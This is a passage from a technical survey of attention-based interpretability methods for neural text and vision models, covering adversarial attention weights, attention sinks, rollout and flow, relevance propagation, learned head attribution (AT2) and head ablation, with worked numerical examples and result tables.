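Models can learn quite different attention weights and perform just as well. With a larger λ, the IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, and its F1 was still 0.905. On SST, the divergence could rise to 0.623 with hardly any extra change in the predictions. Attention was harder to manipulate on Diabetes, where F1 fell to 0.690 when the divergence reached 0.646.

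Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of these results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, but they argue that Jain and Wallace's separate searches greatly exaggerated how easy it is. Those searches found weights further from the originals than the trained adversary did, while changing the predictions less. In one positive review with the words "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread its weight over several words.

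Tutek and Šnajder repeated this experiment and found it hard to interpret. The adversary learns to copy the original model's predictions, not the correct labels, so it also has to copy the mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and similar attention weights. A high divergence is also ambiguous unless the relevant words are known, because the adversary may attend to another reasonable set of words or to irrelevant ones.

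Whether adversarial attention weights should have to be learnable through training depends on the claim being tested. Suppose someone claims that a model classified a review as negative because it gave most of its attention weight to "waste". The natural check is to run the same model on the same review with different attention weights, as Jain and Wallace did. A second model with different hidden states shows that training could have produced another heatmap, but it is not direct evidence of what the first model's prediction depended on. However, Jain and Wallace's check gives the classifier attention weights that its training did not prepare it to handle.

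### Learned weights in a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They took a classifier that processes each word separately, like Jain and Wallace's simpler model, and gave it fixed attention weights from another source during training and testing. They compared equal weights, weights that the simpler model learned for itself, weights from the original recurrent model, and weights from the trained adversary with λ = 0.001. The table gives the F1 score for each.

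| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the recurrent model's weights worked better than those the simpler model learned itself. The adversary's weights did much worse on every dataset except Anemia, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia result to the large share of positive cases and the handful of words that identify them, which make the useful weights hard to replace. The adversary's weights were also closer to the original on Anemia than on the other datasets.

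The results are good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary, because they pick out words that help an independent classifier and the adversary's weights mostly do not. But the test measures how useful the weights are for classification, not whether they explain the recurrent model's predictions. In a recurrent model, the hidden state at "was" may contain information that "waste" appears nearby, so an adversary can put its weight on "was" and still predict correctly. A model given only the word "was" lacks that information and cannot do the same. The adversary's poor score may therefore show only that its weights fall on uninformative words, even though the hidden states at those words were informative.

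The recurrent model also processes the whole text before it computes its weights, so the weights may carry information about the context, or even the class, that the simpler model could not have obtained alone. This may account for some of the improvement over the simpler model's own weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion is more cautious than their title. They find Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing, and they confirm that adversarial weights exist for recurrent models in some classification tasks. They write that researchers should therefore hesitate to treat attention as the one true, faithful account of how a model connects its inputs to its output. They also think it is still largely unknown whether high weights lead a model to its prediction.

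### Removing the part that has no effect

If changing the weights in some directions has no effect on a head's output, one could subtract the component of the weights that lies in those directions and display the rest. Brunner and colleagues compute this remainder, which they call effective attention, without requiring it to sum to 1.

They compared raw and effective attention in BERT-Base on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens there was nothing to remove, so the two were identical, and the correlation between them fell as passages grew longer. Earlier work had found that heads in BERT's middle layers give a large share of their weight to the marker that separates segments of the input. This peak disappeared in the effective weights, which suggests that the weight on the marker contributed little to the heads' output.

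Effective attention can be misleading too. In the opening example, (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both become (0.143, 0.286, 0.429). These numbers sum to 0.857 rather than 1, and the largest is on the third token, even though one of the original sets gave that token no weight. Effective attention depends only on the values and the output, so it is the same for all weights that produce that output from those values, but it doesn't show which weights the layer used.

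Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, changed the calculation so that the weights still sum to 1. Their version, which they call efficient attention, turns both sets in the example into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, but the proof must be wrong, because with the same values of 1, 2 and 3, their method turns the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into approximately (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

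Naim and Asher then applied the calculation to recurrent classifiers and to adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. They report that the original and adversarial weights became nearly the same on IMDB, AG News and SST. The match was worse on 20 Newsgroups, where the adversary's predictions also differed more from the original model's. They conclude that the seemingly different weights share an effective part, which can serve as the explanation.

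This supports heatmaps less than it seems to. For the same hidden states, any two sets of weights that produce the same output have the same efficient weights, whichever words they originally emphasized. Naim and Asher also observe that efficient weights tend to be close to equal. A heatmap that shades every word about equally would be unambiguous, but it would not help anyone find the words behind a prediction.

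### Hidden states that each predict the same class

Tutek and Šnajder looked for the reason why recurrent models tolerate such different weights. In these models, a linear classifier turns the weighted sum of hidden states into a score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the score is also a weighted average:

score = Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the score the classifier would give if all the weight were on hidden state i. An average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so if every hidden state on its own would give a negative prediction, no choice of weights can make the prediction positive.

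Suppose three hidden states have scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. Any attention weights then give a probability between 0.87 and 0.89. If the scores are instead 4, 0 and 0, the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give a probability of 0.93, and the same weights in reverse order give 0.59.

Tutek and Šnajder computed these separate predictions for a sentence from SST. In the ordinary model, most hidden states gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, even at neutral words. On AG News, the average probability from a single hidden state was 0.887. The encoder had apparently spread the evidence so widely that the attention weights made little difference to the prediction. This would explain many of Jain and Wallace's results, and also the Diabetes exception if the evidence there stays in a few hidden states.

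Ordinary training gives the encoder no reason to keep each hidden state close to its own word. Tutek and Šnajder therefore added a penalty for the distance between each hidden state hₜ and the input vector eₜ of the word at that position:

penalty = (δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this method tying, and they then shuffled the attention weights of trained models. The figures, all for the additive score, are F1 in percent with the learned weights, followed by the points lost after shuffling.

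| Dataset | Ordinary model | Points lost | With tying | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying made the predictions much more sensitive to the weights and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. On AG News, the average probability from a single hidden state fell from 0.887 to 0.615. The hidden states also kept more information about their own words. Training the encoder to predict masked words as a second task, instead of tying, usually had a similar but smaller effect.

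Shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary models' F1 by up to 22 points, so it can hurt performance even without tying. This is consistent with Jain and Wallace's finding that predictions for many texts changed little, because a minority of texts can account for a large fall in F1.

The problem was worse in models with more recurrent layers. In preliminary tests on IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered an ordinary model's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With tying, the drops were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points.

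A heatmap can show what a prediction depended on only if the prediction is sensitive to the attention weights. Sensitivity is not enough, because a model could be sensitive to the weight on a hidden state that still contains information from several words. Tutek and Šnajder say that their method is not foolproof and that most of the datasets lack human annotations of the relevant words to check the weights against. They also point to evidence that training can produce attention weights that leave out features a model uses.

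### Weights and information about the output

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) studied hidden states rather than words. They asked whether the hidden states most informative about the model's output receive the largest attention weights. To measure this, they used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

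They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight, then put the top-ranked states from all the texts in one pool, the second-ranked states in another, and so on. After grouping similar vectors into clusters, they estimated the mutual information between each pool and the output. They ranked the pools by average attention weight and by mutual information, then compared the two rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that counts disagreements near the top more heavily.

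The average tau was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. Additive attention with a recurrent encoder reached 0.92. When Wen and colleagues kept the hidden states fixed and trained a new attention layer, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the model, tau usually fell sharply. The attention layer therefore seems to learn where the informative hidden states are. Its ranking was less reliable when the weights were nearly equal.

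These values are much higher than Jain and Wallace's correlations, but they measure something different. Wen and colleagues studied hidden states, and they acknowledge that connecting these states to the input words requires a further step. Pooling also averages over the dataset. A high tau means the top-ranked states are the most informative in general, but the ranking in any particular text could still be poor.

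Wen and colleagues also used Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to train adversaries on seven classification datasets. Tau fell by at most 0.09, which they interpret as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation. The same result can also count against using the weights as an explanation. On AG News, the adversary's weights diverged from the original by 0.664, close to the maximum, but tau fell by only 0.05. Two almost completely different sets of weights therefore did about equally well on this measure, probably because many hidden states in a recurrent model contain the information needed for the prediction.

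## From attention weights to the influence of input tokens in transformers

Most of the classifiers in the dispute over whether attention explains predictions had a single attention layer. In a transformer, a word's influence passes through many heads and layers, and one head's weight is a poor measure of that influence for several reasons. A large weight can have almost no effect if the value vector it multiplies is very short. The residual connection carries information around the attention step, and later layers mix the hidden states again. Weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a token made the output more or less likely. Researchers have tried to correct for each of these problems, and some now train a small model to identify which heads' weights are worth using.

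### Multiplying the weight by the length of the vector

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 3 respectively. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the second contributes one of length 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is five times as long despite the smaller weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this length instead of the weight alone:

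contribution of token i = ‖αᵢ f(xᵢ)‖ = αᵢ ‖f(xᵢ)‖

Here f(xᵢ) is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, which is what the head would add if the token had all the weight. In BERT-Base, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the lengths ‖f(x)‖ typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Many BERT heads put much of their weight on the separator marker. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. When they counted vector length as well as weight, the markers and punctuation contributed little. Clark and colleagues (2019) had guessed that a head puts weight on the separator when the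 head's function doesn't apply to the text. The short vectors show how this could work, since a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output.

Common words also had shorter vectors. Frequency rank, which is higher for rarer words, had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mostly through the values, which a heatmap of the weights can't show.

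Translation allows an outside check because people have annotated which words correspond across the two languages. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times and computed the average alignment error rate (AER, lower is better) for the best layer.

| When the attention is read | Weights alone | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|
| When the decoder produces the word | 47.7% | 41.4% |
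| One step later | 29.8% | 25.0% |

The statistical aligner fast-align scored 28.4% on this task and GIZA++ 21.0%. Using vector lengths helped partly because the end-of-sentence marker, like BERT's separator, had large weights but short vectors. For the later reading, the layer with the largest average contribution was also the best layer, so the best layer could be found without links annotated by people. Choosing the layer this way for the earlier reading gave an error rate of 83.0%, so a large contribution does not by itself mean that a layer links a word to its translation.

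Length is also an incomplete measure of influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum, and a long vector may point in a direction that has little effect on the rest of the network. Measuring length gives a better account of what one attention layer combines, but it doesn't cover what happens to the result afterward.

### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an example of an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the weight from many queries whatever the text is about. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens. The table gives the percentage of such heads.

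| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters. When Gu and colleagues trained their own small models, sinks emerged after one to two thousand training steps. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors were much shorter than the average for other tokens, as with BERT's separator. Its keys were also short, which should lower its attention scores, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which more than offset the effect of their length.

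The first token suits this purpose because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it but prevents later tokens from affecting its hidden states. Gu and colleagues and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) both found that if the mask lets the first few tokens attend to each other, sinks form across all of them. The last column contains zeros because Mistral and LLaMA encode only relative positions, so a text that repeats one token has the same hidden state at every position, and nothing distinguishes the first.

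The leading explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to add, so the head must put the weight somewhere harmless. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this for an artificial task in which each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens up to that point, excluding the start marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

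A single softmax layer can solve this task only by putting nearly all the weight on the start marker, which carries no content, at every position except the trigger. Without this sink, some of the weight at an ordinary position would fall on ordinary tokens, and the output could be zero only if their value vectors were close to zero. But the layer must output the average of those same values at the trigger, so they can't all be close to zero. Ran-Milo also constructed a layer that solves the task without a sink by replacing the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero. The resulting weights don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be zero at once.

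The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. It also concerns a task chosen because it requires an "off" state. But Ran-Milo cites two heads in real models that behave this way. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on code but gives its weight to the first token on Wikipedia text. Gu and colleagues found that language models with up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when they used sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately, instead of softmax.

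A sink can contribute a nonzero vector to a head's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes measurements showing that sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector for every query, so they act like the bias term in an ordinary network layer. Consistent with this, when Gu and colleagues gave models a separate learned key for this purpose, the sink moved from the first token to that key.

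Sinks also form in different ways in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the parts of GPT-2 that produce its sink and notes that each of these parts is missing from some models that still have sinks. So although the softmax may explain why a sink is useful, it does not determine how a model produces one.

### When a sink carries information

A head that puts large weights on a sink is not always idle. In vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*) distinguished two computations that look identical in a heatmap. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head does nothing. In the other, called broadcast, the value vector has an ordinary length and the head adds roughly the same vector to every patch.

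They tested the distinction by changing the values in trained models. Zeroing a do-nothing sink's value hardly affected the image's final representation, but giving the sink an ordinary value changed it. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed the representation substantially. Replacing that value with the corresponding one from another image had a much smaller effect, which suggests that much of what these heads broadcast is the same for every image.

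Researchers have designed new architectures to make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned gate, which can shut the head off directly. Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with and without such gates. With gates, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate pathway for information that all patches share, with a penalty for sending it through attention instead. With both changes, there were 0.03 do-nothing sinks and 0.53 broadcast sinks per image.

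Reducing the number of sinks did not reliably improve the model. The shared pathway without gates left the fewest broadcast sinks (0.04 per image), but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. With both gates and the pathway, accuracy was 60.6%, and the model was slightly better than the original at labeling the parts of an image. These results come from vision models trained for 50 epochs. The trade-off between sinks and performance could differ in language models, where other researchers have reported little or no sink with gated attention.

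A heatmap without sinks is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily more faithful. In a gated model, the attention weights also leave out the effect of the gate, which can cancel a head's whole output when it is nearly closed, whatever the weights are.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema tried to trace information from the input tokens through all the layers. Their first method, attention rollout, treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the weights along each path, then adds the products for all paths from an input token to get that token's total share.

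The steps are as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, which gives one table W per layer.
2. Allow for the residual connection by mixing each table with the identity matrix I, in which every position attends only to itself: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the tables together, from the last layer down to the first.

Suppose a two-layer encoder reads three tokens. In the first layer, the queries at the three positions have weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In the second layer, the query at the third position has weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). A heatmap of the second layer would suggest that the third token supplies most of the result.

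After the correction for the residual connection, the first-layer rows become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.05, 0.55), and the second-layer row becomes (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The first token's share in the final hidden state at the third position is then

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.405

The same calculation gives 0.090 for the second token and 0.505 for the third. The first token's share is four times its weight in the last layer, because the previous layer had already mixed much of the first token into the third position.

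Step 2 assumes an equal split, but the residual connection's real share depends on the vectors. If the example leaves out the residual connection, the shares become 0.72, 0.16 and 0.12, and the first token has the largest share instead of the third. Rollout can therefore misidentify the token that contributed most if 0.5 is a poor estimate of the residual connection's share.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the corrected weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity. The score for an input token is the largest amount that can flow between it and the final hidden state. In the example, no two paths to the same token share a pipe, so the first token's score is

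min(0.05, 0.8) + min(0.05, 0.1) + min(0.9, 0.4) = 0.50

| Token | Weight in the last layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.505 | 0.65 |

The flow scores don't sum to 1, because the method calculates the maximum flow for each token separately. It spreads importance over more tokens than rollout does. It is also slow on long texts, since its running time can grow with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

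### How well rollout and flow predict importance

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key". They compared each method's scores with two measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when an unknown-word marker replaces the word. They also tested DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, on movie reviews. The table gives average rank correlations.

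| Scores | Verb task, word replaced | Verb task, gradient | Movie reviews, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, the raw weights in the first layer reached 0.69 for word replacement and 0.53 for gradients. Most of rollout's advantage over the last layer could therefore be had by reading the weights in the first layer, where the hidden states still mainly represent their own words. On the movie reviews, all the methods were nearly useless by this measure.

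Rollout did no better in later work. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with leave-one-out importance in BERT-Base and found average correlations of 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB. The paper attributes this to rollout ignoring the values and the feed-forward networks. Attention sinks make the problem worse, because rollout counts a sink's full attention weight even if its value vectors are close to zero.

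Causal masks introduce another bias, toward the first tokens, which accumulate large shares at each layer because every query can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only encoders, advise correcting for the number of positions each query can attend to before using either method on a decoder.

Rollout is still used, sometimes with narrower claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to regression models but uses "influence" only for what the rollout calculation passes on, not for what happens to the hidden states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer and notes that the rollout map does not depend on the class. If an image shows a scratch and a dent, the map is the same whether it is used to explain why the model predicted "scratch" or why it didn't predict "dent".

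### Adding a sign

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, published in 2022, measures how often a heavily weighted token counts against the prediction. The test removes the token or image region to which an explanation gives the largest absolute score. If the score was positive, the model should become less confident in its original answer, and if it was negative, more confident. Any other result is a violation. Attention weights are always positive, so they fail the test whenever removing the top-scored item makes the model more confident.

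The usual remedy is the product of weight and gradient, which Serrano and Smith had also used to rank items. With y as the predicted class's score, it is

αᵢ × ∂y/∂αᵢ

Unlike rollout, the product depends on the class, and it can be negative. To find out whether the sign or the size of the gradient matters more, the study tested each without the other. These are the shares of cases that failed:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
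|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

A method that chose signs at random would fail about half the time, so 0.40 is a poor result. In two out of five cases, the darkest region of a heatmap had made the model less sure of its answer. Multiplying by the vector's length did not help, since a length is never negative either.

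The size of the gradient reduced violations even without its sign, probably because it ranks a different item first, one with a strong effect on the answer. The combination worked much better than either part. The combination's violation rate was about 14 points higher in transformers than in the simpler attention models, and adding layers to the simpler models generally increased violations too.

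The test checks only the direction of the top item's effect, so an explanation could pass and still give the wrong size of effect for every token. But the study found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar for explanations that passed and those that failed, so those measures do not detect the failures.

### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, but the softmax makes the weights depend on each other. Take the two tokens from the first example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and add a third with the remaining 0.3. Suppose the values are single numbers and their weighted sum is the score for the predicted class.

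| Weight | Value | Weight × length | Weight × gradient | Fall in score when the token is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.165 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.304 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.310 |

The score is 0.06 − 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.21. Here the gradient with respect to a weight is the token's value, so weight × gradient correctly shows that the token with value −0.5 lowers the score.

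It gets the token with the weight of 0.6 wrong, however. Masking that token gives its weight to the others, and the score rises to (−0.15 + 0.30)/0.4 = 0.375. The token's value is positive but lower than the weighted average, so its presence drags the average down. In general, masking token i lowers the score y by

αᵢ (vᵢ − y) / (1 − αᵢ)

The sign of the effect therefore depends on whether the token's value is above or below the average. The token's own weight and value are not enough to determine this. When a text has many tokens with small weights, the product of weight and gradient is closer to the true effect if the average is near zero.

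### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the input words. The relevance scores at every layer should sum to the output score. At a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to its contribution z:

Rᵢ = (zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ) × R

In the example, the contributions are 0.06, −0.15 and 0.30, which sum to the score of 0.21. With a single attention layer, LRP gives the same result as weight × gradient. In a deep transformer, LRP also propagates the score through the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the residual connections.

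Relevance is hard to divide in attention because attention multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input. According to You and colleagues, there are two main ways to divide it. CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP is in principle more complete, because CP-LRP gives a word no credit for directing attention to another word.

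Equal division is flawed because its explanation depends on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues demonstrate with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3 and then the result by 4, the rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the rule assigns 12 to the 2 and 6 each to the 3 and the 4. Both orders compute the same function, and in both, setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24. They found the same effect in small image classifiers without a softmax, where the AttnLRP scores of two networks that computed the same function in a different order had a correlation of only 0.79.

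They then compared both methods with leave-one-out importance in BERT-Base.

| Method | Correlation on SST | Correlation on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Treating the weights as constants more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB, where the texts are longer. To find which layers produced the effect, You and colleagues switched methods in only some layers at a time. Treating the weights as constants brought the largest gains in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the earlier layers.

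The way words change the weights still matters, and the masking example shows that it can even reverse the sign of a token's effect. You et al. suggest that the softmax rule in AttnLRP approximates this influence badly. The rule estimates the effect of a small change in the scores, whereas removing a word is a large change. The estimate is also least informative when the weights are nearly equal, as they were in several of the later layers, so leaving the influence out may do less damage than estimating it badly.

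The evidence comes from only one model and two datasets of reviews, and which method ranks higher depends on the test. When You et al. deleted words in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words slightly better than CP-LRP on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75).

### Learning which heads to use

All of these methods apply a fixed formula to the weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method for finding the parts of a prompt that influenced a language model's answer. AT2 instead measures the effect of removing text in many examples and learns which heads' weights predict it.

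AT2 has one coefficient θ for each head. To score a passage s, it adds up the weight that the answer's tokens give to the passage in each head, averages over those tokens, and combines the heads:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ × (average weight on s in head h)

Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.7 and passage B 0.1, while another head, whose weights don't depend on the content, gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A simple average ranks B first, with 0.45 against 0.40 for A. If training has given the heads coefficients of 1 and 0.05, the weighted sums are 0.705 for A and 0.14 for B.

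To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 altered versions of each, masking each source token with a probability of one half. For each version, they recorded how likely the model was to generate the same answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with that likelihood. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. To explain a new answer, AT2 needs only the attention weights from generating it. Recomputing them, if necessary, takes less than half the time of one run.

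In one example, a model read a football report and stated the distances of a kicker's three field goals. The head with the highest coefficient attended to those three numbers in the report, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended to unrelated text. On new examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much the answer's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring passages or tokens, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than gradients and the average weight over all heads. It came close to a method that tests many removals separately for each answer and needs at least 32 runs per answer to match AT2.

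The average over heads was fairly accurate for some models and very poor for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 worked well even for those models, so the attention weights contained the information but averaging lost it. The coefficients also carried over between tasks, since AT2 performed about as well after training on a general set of instructions as after training on the task itself.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to delete less important passages before asking the model again. This improved its answers to questions that required combining two passages from a longer list. However, if the model's first answer relied on the wrong passage, AT2 would presumably keep that passage.

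This is perhaps the best evidence that attention weights can support claims about influence, but the claims rest on the removals used in training. The weights would not have been enough without the coefficients. Because the coefficients are the same for every input, AT2 cannot detect when a usually informative head is idle or its value vectors are short.

AT2 also assumes that the effects of removing different passages add up. In the three-token example, masking the token with weight 0.6 raises the score by 0.165, and masking the one with weight 0.3 raises it by 0.304. Masking both leaves all the weight on the token with value 3, so the score rises by 2.79, about six times the sum of the separate effects. The gap is usually much smaller in a long text, where no single removal shifts much of the weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that additive models often predict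 the effects of removals well. However, additive scores cannot represent repeated evidence, where either of two passages is enough for the answer.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason in text about images. For each stretch of reasoning and each region of the image, the method records the average attention weight in every head, which gives 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A learned estimator uses these numbers to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. Because the weights are already available, the method can show the relevant regions while the model is still writing. The estimator was trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, so its estimates may be less reliable when the model is making a mistake.

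## Testing attention heads by changing them

Masking a passage can show that a model used it, but not which part of the model did. To find out, researchers change individual attention heads in a trained model and measure how its output changes. In these tests, a large attention weight is only a hint about which head to test.

### Removing or replacing a head's output

Ablation removes a head's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many inputs. Suppose a head adds 5.2 to the score of the predicted word in one text and 5.0 on average. Zero ablation removes 5.2 from the score, but mean ablation removes only 0.2, because nearly all of this head's contribution is the same for every text. The rest of the network was trained with that constant present, so zero ablation can disrupt the prediction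 in ways unrelated to what the head took from this text.

Patching replaces a head's output with its output on another input. Suppose one text mentions Aunt Sally and another is identical except that it says Aunt Mary. A researcher saves a head's output on the Mary text and inserts it while the model processes the Sally text. If "Mary" becomes more likely as the next word, the head carries information about the name. But patching a head that does the same thing in both texts has no effect, even if the model needs that head. Ablation is therefore the better test of whether the model needs a head, while patching is better for finding what information the head carries. Neither shows whether the head changed the output directly or by affecting later heads.

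A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because other heads may compensate. Two heads may copy the same word, so removing either one changes little. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced such redundant paths in GPT-2 on the task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. A later head may also start attending to a word when an earlier head stops. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, suspect that this happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. They had to alter roughly 3–10% of its heads to change a prediction, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention weights of all the other heads.

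### Early pruning results

In 2019, two groups used ablation to test how many heads a transformer needs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that Michel and colleagues set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero in turn and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch and trained the model to set it, with a penalty for keeping heads on. In both studies, the models could lose most of their heads without failing badly.

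Testing heads one at a time can't show that most heads are useless, because it can't distinguish a useless head from one with a duplicate. If 20 heads form ten pairs of duplicates, each looks dispensable when tested alone, although removing all 20 would destroy ten functions. Using learned switches to select heads jointly avoids this problem, but Kadem and Zheng point out that the selection then depends on the strength of the penalty and the details of training.

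### Where a head attends and what it writes

Multiplying the matrices within each of a head's two circuits gives a single matrix for the query–key circuit, W_QK, and another for the value–output circuit, W_OV. Without the division by √d, they give:

score of position i = x_qᵀ W_QK xᵢ

contribution of position i = αᵢ W_OV xᵢ

Here x_q and xᵢ are the hidden states at the query position and at position i. Researchers say that the head "writes" the sum of these contributions at the query position. A heatmap shows only the result of the query–key circuit, so two heads with identical heatmaps can write different information.

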